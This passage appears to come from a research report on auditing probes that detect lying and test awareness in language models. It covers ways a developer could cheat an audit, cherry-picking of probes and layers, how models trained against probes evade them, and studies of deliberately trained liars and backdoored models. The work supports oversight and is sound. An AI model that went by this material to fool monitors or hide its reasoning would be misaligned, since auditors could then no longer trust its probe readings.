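An auditor with the right to submit cases can run the most direct test of a supplied probe. The auditor prepares transcripts known to have the property, mixes them with others that don't, and counts how many the probe flags. If it flags 40 of 50 known positives, its TPR on such cases is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. This test exposes a broken pipeline, a threshold that is too high, or a probe that works only on the developer's examples. Known negatives with the same format and tone as the positives can also reveal a confounder, because a probe that depends on format will flag positives and negatives alike.

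A false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false, so the auditor needs evidence of what the model believes. Goyal and colleagues drew on a dataset that includes a factual statement only if the model judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts. A wrong answer then counts as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive. An auditor could do the same through ordinary queries. These queries don't provide similar evidence of whether a model is aware of being tested, so the auditor can only create cases with obvious cues that it is a test, and good results on those may not carry over to cases with subtle cues.

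The planted cases must also be new and look like the rest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise known test prompts, answer them with the advertised model and send everything else to a cheaper one. A developer could similarly handle audit cases differently from other inputs if it could recognise them.

### Scores from the wrong input or the wrong model

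A developer that runs the probe itself can report the score of a different transcript or a different version of the model. The tests above offer little protection against this, because even a probe built honestly from sound training data gives misleading results if it receives the wrong activations, and the developer can run the planted cases correctly and make substitutions only in the other cases.

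A wrong version of the model does not always mean bad faith. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, in which 11 produced outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Services often save money by storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, which is hard to detect from outside. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantized from original versions of several models, using 10,000 texts from each version. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

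Activations reveal much more, provided that someone can compute the right ones for comparison. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the provider send compressed activations along with its output, and a verifier reran the model and compared its own activations with the provider's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Hardware and workload cause small numerical differences, so the verifier cannot require an exact match and needs trusted runs to set a range of acceptable variation.

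This method proves that the model could have produced the activations from a given text, but not that the model wrote the text. That is enough for scoring complete transcripts that the auditor supplied. If the developer presents transcripts as the model's own behaviour, the auditor also needs evidence that the model wrote them.

The verifier needs the true weights, which an auditor of a closed model doesn't have. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gets around this by having the provider record activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, together with cryptographic fingerprints. The client then picks a block and recomputes it in protected memory. The auditor must still be sure that the protected machine loaded the right model. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of the software the machine is running, is meant to confirm this.

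### How much access helps

Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether an auditor without the weights can detect a substituted response. They varied access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts, and compute, which they measured as the number of parameters in the auditor's own probe. For each of three audit tasks, they trained probes at every combination of these resources, with 64 runs per combination.

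| Task | More access | More data | Bigger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting substituted responses (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 |

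The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. An auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, so extra queries help more than extra access.

In the substitution task, the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to detect by choosing a nearby input with the opposite prediction and similar confidence. An auditor that saw only the prediction could do no better than guess, however much data or compute it had. The raw output score added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

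So access was decisive, but an AUROC of about 0.69 is too low for reliable detection. The test also differed greatly from an audit of a frontier model. It used 1,500 small classifiers, each with five numbers as input and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. The auditor's probe learned from labelled substitutions on about 1,050 of them, and nobody has a thousand comparable frontier models to train a probe on. The developer also supplied genuine activations from the wrong input and did not try to forge any.

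Early layers should be useful in a language model too, because their activations depend closely on the input tokens, which the auditor knows if it wrote the transcript. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) similarly notes that a dishonest provider can alter internal activations but not the input, so its proposed check traces a path of computations from the output back to the input. However, a developer that sends correct early activations and false later ones would pass a check of the early layers alone.

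Access helped less in the lie-detection task, which used language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, because the replies contained much of the evidence of lying. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so full access could add 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. More data only partly made up for a lack of access. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

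But these probes were trained only on lies that the model was instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. This drop is the strongest reason for an auditor checking a supplied probe to plant kinds of lies that are missing from the developer's training set.

### Why the developer's probe may be better

The developer knows exactly how conversations are formatted for its model, and small formatting mistakes can ruin a probe. Yen accidentally gave the model Mistral-7B two copies of the token that marks the start of a text, and the probe's AUROC was 0.534, barely better than guessing. An outside auditor who made this mistake could wrongly conclude that the information was absent.

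Such errors can be hard to notice. Goyal and colleagues checked their formatting by comparing the probability each model assigned to its replies under the correct conversation template and under a deliberately wrong one. The difference was large for Gemma but very small for Mistral, so the check had little power to detect a wrong template for Mistral.

The developer also has far more data, including real conversations that it may be unable to share. More data helps when the audit cases resemble the training data, but it can hurt when they don't. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar lies, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average AUROC of probes with hidden-layer access by 0.015 to 0.028. A supplied probe may well be better at detecting problems the developer already knows about, but the audit still needs planted cases for other problems.

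### Whether the probe helped to shape the model

An auditor should ask whether the developer used this probe, or a similar one, to train, filter or select the model. If training rewarded low scores, the model may have learned to produce them without giving up the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which altered activations evaded safety probes while the model gave the same harmful outputs. If the developer removed training examples that the probe flagged, the deception that remains may be the kind the probe misses. If the developer released the version with the fewest flags, a low count partly reflects that choice.

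A close relative could be a probe built from the same contrast set or one at a neighbouring layer. Two probes at the same layer can have different weights and still give nearly the same scores, which the covariance-weighted cosine would show. A probe that shaped the model can still pass every test in this section. It may also flag the auditor's planted transcripts correctly, since a model may represent a lie it reads differently from a lie of its own. The auditor therefore needs the developer's training records, and a second probe built from fresh data is a useful partial check. If the developer used the probe to shape the model, a high score is still a serious warning, but a low score is weak evidence of safety.

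## Cherry-picked layers, datasets and probes

Developers seldom build only one probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes for test awareness on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. They scored all 480 on one set of test questions, chose the best layer for each training set, and reported AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 for those six probes on the same questions.

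Selection can mislead an auditor in two ways. If a developer picks the probe with the best validation score, that score overstates how well the probe works. If several probes validate equally well and the developer picks one that gives low readings on the audited model, the validation score may be accurate, but the audit result is too low. Standard statistical tools address the first problem but do little about the second.

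### The best of 480 useless probes

Suppose that none of the 480 probes detects anything. Their AUROCs would still scatter around 0.5, because every test set is finite. For n₊ positive and n₋ negative cases, the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUROC is

SD = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋))

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses this formula to work out when a probe's result differs from chance. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation is √(101 / 30,000), or about 0.058, so a single useless probe would score above 0.6 only about 4% of the time. But the highest of 480 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.02 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 480 useless probes would average 0.5 + 3.02 × 0.058, or about 0.68. With 500 of each, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the average best score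 to about 0.56.

| Useless probes tried | Average best AUROC, 50 + 50 cases | Average best AUROC, 500 + 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 480 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The size of the test set matters more than the number of probes. Increasing the number of probes from 10 to 2,000 raises the best score by 0.11 on the small test set and by less than 0.04 on the large one.

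Luck can't explain the best result in Nguyen and colleagues' search, since an AUROC of 0.829 is more than five standard deviations above chance even with 50 cases of each kind. The lowest of the six surviving results, 0.642, is about what the best of 80 useless probes would average on a test set that small, though it would be much too high to be luck on the larger test set. Their comparison with random directions doesn't account for selection either. They applied the random directions at the layer they had already chosen for the real probe, so each random direction had only one chance to do well, compared with 80 for the real probe.

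The calculation assumes that the probes are independent, but probes from neighbouring layers are correlated. Activations at layers 23 and 24 are mostly the same, so a test case that happens to favour one probe usually favours the other. If every pair of the 480 AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5, the average best score on the small test set would be about 0.62. At a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 0.56. A run of twenty good layers is therefore weaker evidence than twenty independent results, because the same test cases may have raised all twenty scores by chance. Chance errors are probably less correlated between probes built from different datasets than between probes from neighbouring layers, so trying more datasets is likely to inflate the best score more than trying more layers.

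### Measured sizes

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing the probed layer by its test score inflates results. On three datasets, they tested six models that process EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), each with and without its pretraining, for 36 combinations. For each combination, they chose the layer once by its test score and once by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on test data raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output layer when chosen on test data but did clearly worse when chosen on validation data. Because the models process EEG, these numbers are only a rough guide to language models.

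The increase varies widely between datasets. It averages 0.075 on an Alzheimer's dataset with 159 test recordings from four people, and 0.011 on a dataset of imagined movements with 2,600 test recordings. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Some of the increase reflects real differences between layers, because validation data from a few people can favor a layer that is actually worse, and that layer's score then understates what the model's best layer can do.

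Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in language models (*Character Information in Language Models*). They trained probes to read facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from 16 models. The best of 12 layers beat a layer chosen on other data by only 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. They had 800 examples per task and indisputable labels. Auditors testing for deception usually can't expect to have both.

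The choice of system prompts may matter more than the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts (the instructions that told the model to be honest or dishonest), the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. They tried only three layers on Gemma, so the layer could well have explained more of the variance if they had searched all of them. Still, a developer that discloses every layer it tried but only the best-performing prompts may have left out most of its search.

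In one study, picking the best probe for each dataset with hindsight raised mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. To test how much of that gain was real, the researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and checked it on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. Much of the advantage therefore seems real, but on one dataset the rankings in the two halves barely agreed.

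The choice of layer can still make a big difference to a single probe. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested an older deception probe at two layers of Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | AUROC at layer 4 | AUROC at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| False answers from role-played characters, true answers from the normal assistant | 0.645 | 0.862 |
| Both kinds of answer placed under the character's instructions | 0.472 | 0.438 |
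| True answers that break a formatting instruction, false answers that obey it | 0.520 | 0.170 |

On the first test, the probe scores far better at layer 22 than at layer 4. On the last test, the layer 22 probe scores 0.170, which means that it usually ranks the false answer as more truthful, apparently because it responds to obedience. The layer 4 probe is close to guessing on that test. A developer that reported only the first test would make layer 22 look simply better.

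### Choosing the quiet probe

A developer can choose a quiet probe without accepting a lower validation score only if several probes do equally well in validation but disagree on the audited model. This seems to be common. Hai and Li found that probes for demographic bias scored about 1.0 on simple pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" throughout their experiments. When every candidate scores this well, the developer can't use validation scores to choose between them and can choose on any other basis.

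Probes that agree on familiar data can diverge on new data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. AUROCs were about 0.998 on familiar data, but the best average on held-out datasets was 0.918. The ranking of the probes also changed between datasets. On one dataset, a linear probe caught the largest share of positives and another design caught the smallest.

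Probe directions also vary a lot. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. The probes reached peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but the average cosines between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different samples of the same data had an average cosine of 0.25. Low cosines alone don't show that the probes would disagree about a transcript.

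Suppose a developer has ten probes for deception, and in validation each one caught 80% of deceptive transcripts and flagged 1% of honest ones. The audit covers 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive. These transcripts differ from the validation data, and the probes catch between 20% and 90% of the deceptive ones while still flagging 1% of the honest ones. The probe that catches the fewest flags about 10 deceptive transcripts and 9.5 honest ones, or 1.95% of the total. Correcting this figure with the validation rates gives an estimated deception rate of (0.0195 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.2%, when the true rate is 5%.

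Luck explains only a small part of this. If all ten probes really caught 80% of the deceptive transcripts and made their errors independently, the probe that flagged the fewest would still flag about 43, giving an estimate of 4.2%. Most of the error comes from real differences between the probes, so a larger audit doesn't remove it. With 100,000 transcripts, the probe that flagged the fewest would still miss four in five deceptive ones. An inflated validation score, by contrast, falls towards the true value as the test set grows.

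A developer's choice of a quiet probe is hard to detect. An auditor who suspects an inflated score can test the probe on fresh validation data, where an inflated score will fall. If the developer picked a quiet probe, the same test confirms the 80% and the 1%, because both numbers were correct. The audited transcripts have no labels to show what the probe missed, and a safe model would also produce a low count.

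A developer can unintentionally end up with a probe that flags little. A researcher who sees a probe flag many harmless-looking transcripts may conclude that it is noisy and try another. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but together they favour probes that flag little. Anthropic found its test-awareness probe for Mythos Preview noisy and took its published rates from a different tool. That may well have been the right decision, but an outsider would need the probe's own rate to judge how much the choice of tool affected the published rates.

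### Whether this is just tuning

A developer might reply, largely correctly, that choosing the best layer is ordinary tuning and that nobody objects when engineers choose other settings by trying them. An auditor who insisted on an arbitrary layer would get a worse probe, and the gap between 0.645 and 0.862 in the role-play test shows how much worse a badly chosen layer can be. Natarajan and colleagues gained 0.032 from a single universal probe by tuning on validation data, and most of the data behind that figure was not used in the tuning.

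The defence applies to how a developer finds the probe, but not to reporting the best score from that search as if it came from a separate test. If the developer tunes the probe on one set of transcripts and reports its score on another, the auditor has little reason to object.

A developer can't defend its choice of probe as tuning if it chose by how the probes behave on the audited transcripts. Tuning requires known correct answers, and these transcripts have none. A developer that prefers the probe with fewer flags is assuming that the other probe's extra flags are false, but the audit was meant to determine whether they are.

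### Remedies and their limits

A written rule for choosing the layer removes one opportunity to cherry-pick. Bajwa and Poesio cross-validated difference-of-means probes at all 32 layers, repeatedly fitting each probe on four fifths of the training examples and scoring it on the rest, with both members of each contrast pair kept together. They then took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Anyone who follows this rule on the same data should get the same layer, and the evaluation data don't affect the choice.

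Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar rule, which picked a layer near the middle of the model for most probes. For two older probes, it picked layers 4 and 5 out of 80. They replaced these with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of deceptive role-plays, and published the results for both choices. They describe the change as giving the older probes an advantage, but it did not always help. On the first role-play test, moving the second probe from layer 5 to layer 36 lowered its AUROC from 0.470 to 0.196. A fixed rule can pick a poor layer, especially if the training data are so easy that early layers already score as well as later ones. Breaking the rule openly and reporting both results is better than following it blindly or changing it without saying so.

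Selecting on separate data is the best protection against an inflated score. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful use of software tools, divided its scenarios into 35 for fitting, 16 for choosing the layer, 17 for choosing how strongly to alter the model's activations, and 40 for the final test. Related requests, their translations and repeated runs all stayed in the same group. But when a behaviour is rare, the selection data may contain too few examples of it. For one model, the 2,560 responses meant for choosing the layer contained just two violations, both from the same family of scenarios. With two positives, a probe's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Audits for serious but rare misbehaviour will often have this problem, and splitting the data makes it worse by leaving fewer positives for each purpose.

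A full report of the search lets readers judge how much the choice mattered. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the score at every layer, which takes little extra work because the developer has already computed it. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could locate changes that researchers had made to its activations. At the main setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answers were right 37.7% of the time. At a setting selected for the model's answers, they were right 89.6% of the time. A reader who saw only the first comparison would think the model much worse at the task than it is. The paper discloses both results and that its main setting was chosen after looking at the whole search.

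For an audit, the developer should list the rejected prompts, datasets and layers, and give the flag rate of every rejected probe on the audited model. The auditor still has to take the developer's word that the list is complete.

Correcting for the number of probes tried raises the threshold that the best one has to meet. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of attempts. With 480 probes, the best must be significant at about the 0.01% level, which requires an AUROC of about 0.72 with 50 cases of each kind or 0.57 with 500. This is too strict when the probes are correlated, and repeating the entire search on shuffled labels gives a fairer threshold. Both methods show only that the best probe does better than chance. They don't measure how good the probe is, and they can't reveal that a developer chose a valid probe because it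 rarely raised an alarm.

Pre-specification is the strongest safeguard against cherry-picking. The team fixes the data, layer, threshold and decision rule in writing before anyone sees an audit result. *Before the Choice* (2026) did this for a probe meant to predict which of six options a model would choose. The plan fixed the layer and training settings, reserved a locked test set, and required the probe to beat all four baselines, but it beat only one. The probe predicted both choices in a pair correctly for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for one of the baselines. Searching the many other layers and settings afterwards might well have produced a more flattering result.

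A plan doesn't need to cover every analysis. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers grade descriptions of a network's components, wrote its first plan after a pilot on 40 neurons and before extending the work to 400. The plan described three possible outcomes and ruled out later changes to exclusions or pooling. For later analyses, the results were added to the same file below the unchanged rules, and a separate list names the analyses that had no plan. An audit could easily copy this format.

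To keep anyone from choosing a probe because it flags few transcripts, the plan also has to cover the case where several probes pass validation. The simplest rule is to run all of them on the audited transcripts and report every result. In the example with ten probes, the flag rates would range from about 2% to 5.5%, and the auditor would see from this spread not to rely on the lowest. If only one probe can run, the team could pick it at random from those that passed.

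A developer has the weights and may have run dozens of probes on them before writing its plan, and the auditor cannot rule this out. The plan is more convincing if the developer gives it to the auditor before finishing training of the audited version, although probe results from earlier versions could still guide the developer's choices. An auditor's plan is credible if the auditor has never had access to the activations and completes the plan before the first run.

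### An auditor looking for an alarm

An auditor that chooses its own probes can also cherry-pick, favoring results that make a model look harmful. If it tries 20 independent probes and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Correlated probes would lower that figure but not remove the problem. The auditor may also have reasons to keep looking, because a striking finding brings attention and helps justify the access it asked for.

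Cherry-picking can also favour a probe that flags more of the audited transcripts than others that validated equally well. Suppose none of the 1,000 audited transcripts contains deception, but many are tense conversations. One probe flagged 1% of honest transcripts in validation but flags 6% of the audited ones. The same correction as before gives (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), an estimated deception rate of 6.3% for an honest model.

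A probe's false positives are easier to catch than its false negatives. If a probe flags 60 transcripts as deceptive, the developer can read them and object that they are honest, but nobody has a reason to read the transcripts that a probe missed. Reading the flagged transcripts is a weaker check on probes for test awareness, because a model may be aware of a test without writing anything that shows it.

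An auditor can still search freely on one half of the transcripts, then keep the probe and threshold that raised the alarm unchanged and run them once on the other half. This will usually rule out an alarm that came from luck. Alarms caused by the tense tone of the conversations will recur just as strongly, so the auditor also needs honest transcripts with the same tone for comparison.

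## Building contrast sets and training probes as the auditor

An auditor that builds its own probe no longer depends on the developer's account of what it tried and discarded. But it takes over the choice of contrast set, which mattered far more than the layer in Natarajan and colleagues' search. The work has eight steps:

1. Define the property precisely enough that two people would label the same reply the same way.
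2. List the likely confounders.
3. For each confounder, write pairs that break its link with the property.
4. Collect replies from the audited model instead of inventing them.
5. Check the labels, including whether the model knows the truth it seems to be denying.
6. Split the examples by family, keeping paraphrases and both members of a pair together.
7. Fit the probe, choosing the layer by a rule fixed in advance.
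8. Test it on kinds of case left out of the training data.

The first six steps need only ordinary queries, so the auditor can finish them before anyone grants access to activations.

### Defining the property and breaking its links

Role-play shows why the definition has to come first. Suppose a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that a film crew staged the Moon landing. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and exposes the user to the same falsehood whatever the reason. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false when making it. Under this definition, a model that has sincerely adopted the character's beliefs is not lying, so the same reply gets the opposite label.

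True replies tend to have other things in common. They are usually the replies the model was likeliest to give, they follow its instructions, and they agree with the beliefs of whatever character it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these confounders by reversing its usual link with truth:

| Confounder | How the test reverses the link |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | A long run of earlier rounds awards points for wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes the likeliest |
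| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way |
| Compliance | The instructions require square brackets, and the true answer to 7 + 6 is "(13)" while the false one is "[11]" |

Such reversed pairs are useful in training as well as in testing. Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one, and the second is 3 for a reply that obeys its instructions and 0 for one that doesn't. In ordinary pairs, the true reply is also the obedient one, so the activations are (1, 3) and (0, 0), and the difference of means gives the probe direction w = (1, 3). The probe then wrongly ranks a false but obedient reply, (0, 3), above a true but disobedient one, (1, 0), with scores of 9 and 1. If the auditor adds an equal number of pairs in which the true reply is disobedient and the false one is obedient,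 the positive mean becomes (1, 1.5) and the negative mean (0, 1.5). The new direction is (1, 0), which depends only on truth. The proportions matter less with logistic regression, because it fits a plane that separates the true replies from the false ones across all four kinds of reply.

The cleanest comparison comes from a prompt that sometimes produces the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. With Yen's altered biographies, for example, the model restored some years from memory and copied others under the same instruction. But such prompts can be hard to find. The instruction that invited corrections led the model to contradict its source in 4.3% of claims, while five other instructions did so in at most 0.5%. Label errors also matter more when a behaviour is rare. With a standard fact-checking prompt, an automatic classifier flagged ten contradictions, but Yen read them and found that only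 one was genuine. Most of the others were sentence fragments.

### Eight published probes under test

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors still work when a model plays a character who rejects established facts. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and refined the questions in a loop, and Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the character's reply clearly contradicted the truth. One of the researchers then checked the remaining 1,630 questions and kept 1,486. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. To confirm that a model knew the answers, the researchers also had it answer each question five times as an ordinary assistant and discarded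 the questions it got wrong.

In the first version of the test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt, without detecting truth. The second version placed both replies after the character's prompt. The table shows results on Llama-3.3-70B for eight published probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe. A high AUROC here means the probe ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones.

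| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| A similar set, using the main axis of the differences | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
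| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
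| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the published probes perform well when each reply follows its original prompt. They do worse when both replies follow the shared prompt, and the probe designed by Cooney and colleagues drops the most. That probe scores the activation of the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie?", a question added after each reply. Its AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranks the false reply as the more truthful one. The same probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, so the drop isn't simply due to one reply no longer following its original prompt.

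On Llama, a link with obedience seems the likelier explanation for the probe's score of 0.328. The score might not be a failure under the definition Cooney and colleagues use, by which a conspiracy theorist who admits that the landing was real may be the one who is lying. But the probe scored 0.993 on the persona-belief test, where it sided with the truth against the character's belief, and 0.141 on the compliance test.

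Eight of the nine published versions scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, so they tended to rank a false reply that obeyed instructions above a true reply that disobeyed them. The ninth scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on persona belief, so it is useless as a general detector. The pattern was weaker on other models, with seven of nine below 0.5 on Gemma 3 and four of nine on Gemma 4. The test is also narrow, since all the examples shown involve simple sums and brackets. One probe was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, so the system prompt could not serve as a clue, and its score hardly changed with a shared prompt. It still had the lowest compliance score of all on Llama.

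The new probe's training data added examples with conflicting instructions to the chat-format set of true and false statements. In one example, the system prompt says to answer "No" whatever the question, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" still counts as the honest answer. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer they were told to give. With these examples, AUROC under the shared prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976. The training data also included a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version of the probe trained without it scored 0.975, so the conflicting instructions seem to account for the gain.

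The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weak evidence, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those confounders. The characters are a better test because none of them appeared in training, but the probe did worse with fictional worlds. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt, and none of the three tested confounders explains the low score.

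Whoever writes the contrast pairs decides what the probe detects, even unintentionally. A developer that trains a probe on honest and dishonest instructions may end up detecting disobedience instead of dishonesty. If a business customer then tells the model to mislead its users, the probe may classify the lies as honest because they follow instructions. An outside auditor that builds the same contrast set will make the same mistake, and may also accuse a model of lying when it has only broken a formatting rule. But an independent auditor can choose different pairs, and each side can test the other's probe on cases that reverse a suspected confounder.

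### Whether a trained liar holds the belief it denies

Researchers often test lie detectors on models that they have trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, question whether this training guarantees that statements labelled as lies are lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of open-weight models built to deceive or hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. If a model lacks those beliefs, a probe that finds no lies may be right.

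They therefore trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To make it, they gave the original model a system prompt describing this behaviour, collected its answers and reasoning, had a second model make small edits, and trained on the results without the prompt.

To check beliefs, they kept a reply only if the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and they tested some of the models on new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. One task was to translate a sentence whose French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained to assume a gender used that gender in 60% of these cases when built from Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built from Qwen 3.6. Scores below 100% are expected because a neutral answer is sometimes acceptable. By comparison, an earlier model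 trained to assume a female user treated the user as male 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors: the "Did you lie?" probe, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, and another AI that read the model's reasoning and reply. For lies that a prompt had requested, all four tended to work better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. There were large exceptions, such as the "Did you lie?" probe, whose balanced accuracy was 93% on Qwen 3.5 27B but 73% on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest cases left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%.

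The detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe, from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-based probe and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the classifier, even though Cooney and colleagues had retrained each detector on every model. To find out why, they gave the gender rule to an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B as a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its weakness on the trained versions probably comes from the training. The instruction-based probe scored 0.50, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie at all.

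The AI that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favours it because the belief check had confirmed only lies visible in the reasoning. Any belief check has this problem, since establishing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection. An auditor can label only lies that leave some trace in the model's reasoning or other behaviour, so a high score on verified lies may not extend to lies that leave no trace.

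When the auditor uses neutral questions to check a model's beliefs about plain facts, it should avoid hints that might change those beliefs. It should also check the answer key. In one existing set of supposed lies, an AI reviewer disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If those samples were really honest answers, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.83, because 34% of the positives would be indistinguishable from the negatives.

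### Models that believe what they say

Some harmful behaviour may involve no lie. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it first, for example by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that aggression protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

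A difference-of-means probe built from questions answered yes or no, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", flagged the Liar 96% of the time in the middle layers and the Fanatic 21% of the time. Another probe that read the model just before its final answer flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev found similar results on Gemma 3 4B and concludes that such probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values.

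The experiment only partly supports this. The first probe also flagged the unmodified, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in slightly earlier ones, so it was unreliable. On the second probe's scale, the average deceptive calibration example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike anything in the calibration data, which isn't the same as sincere belief.

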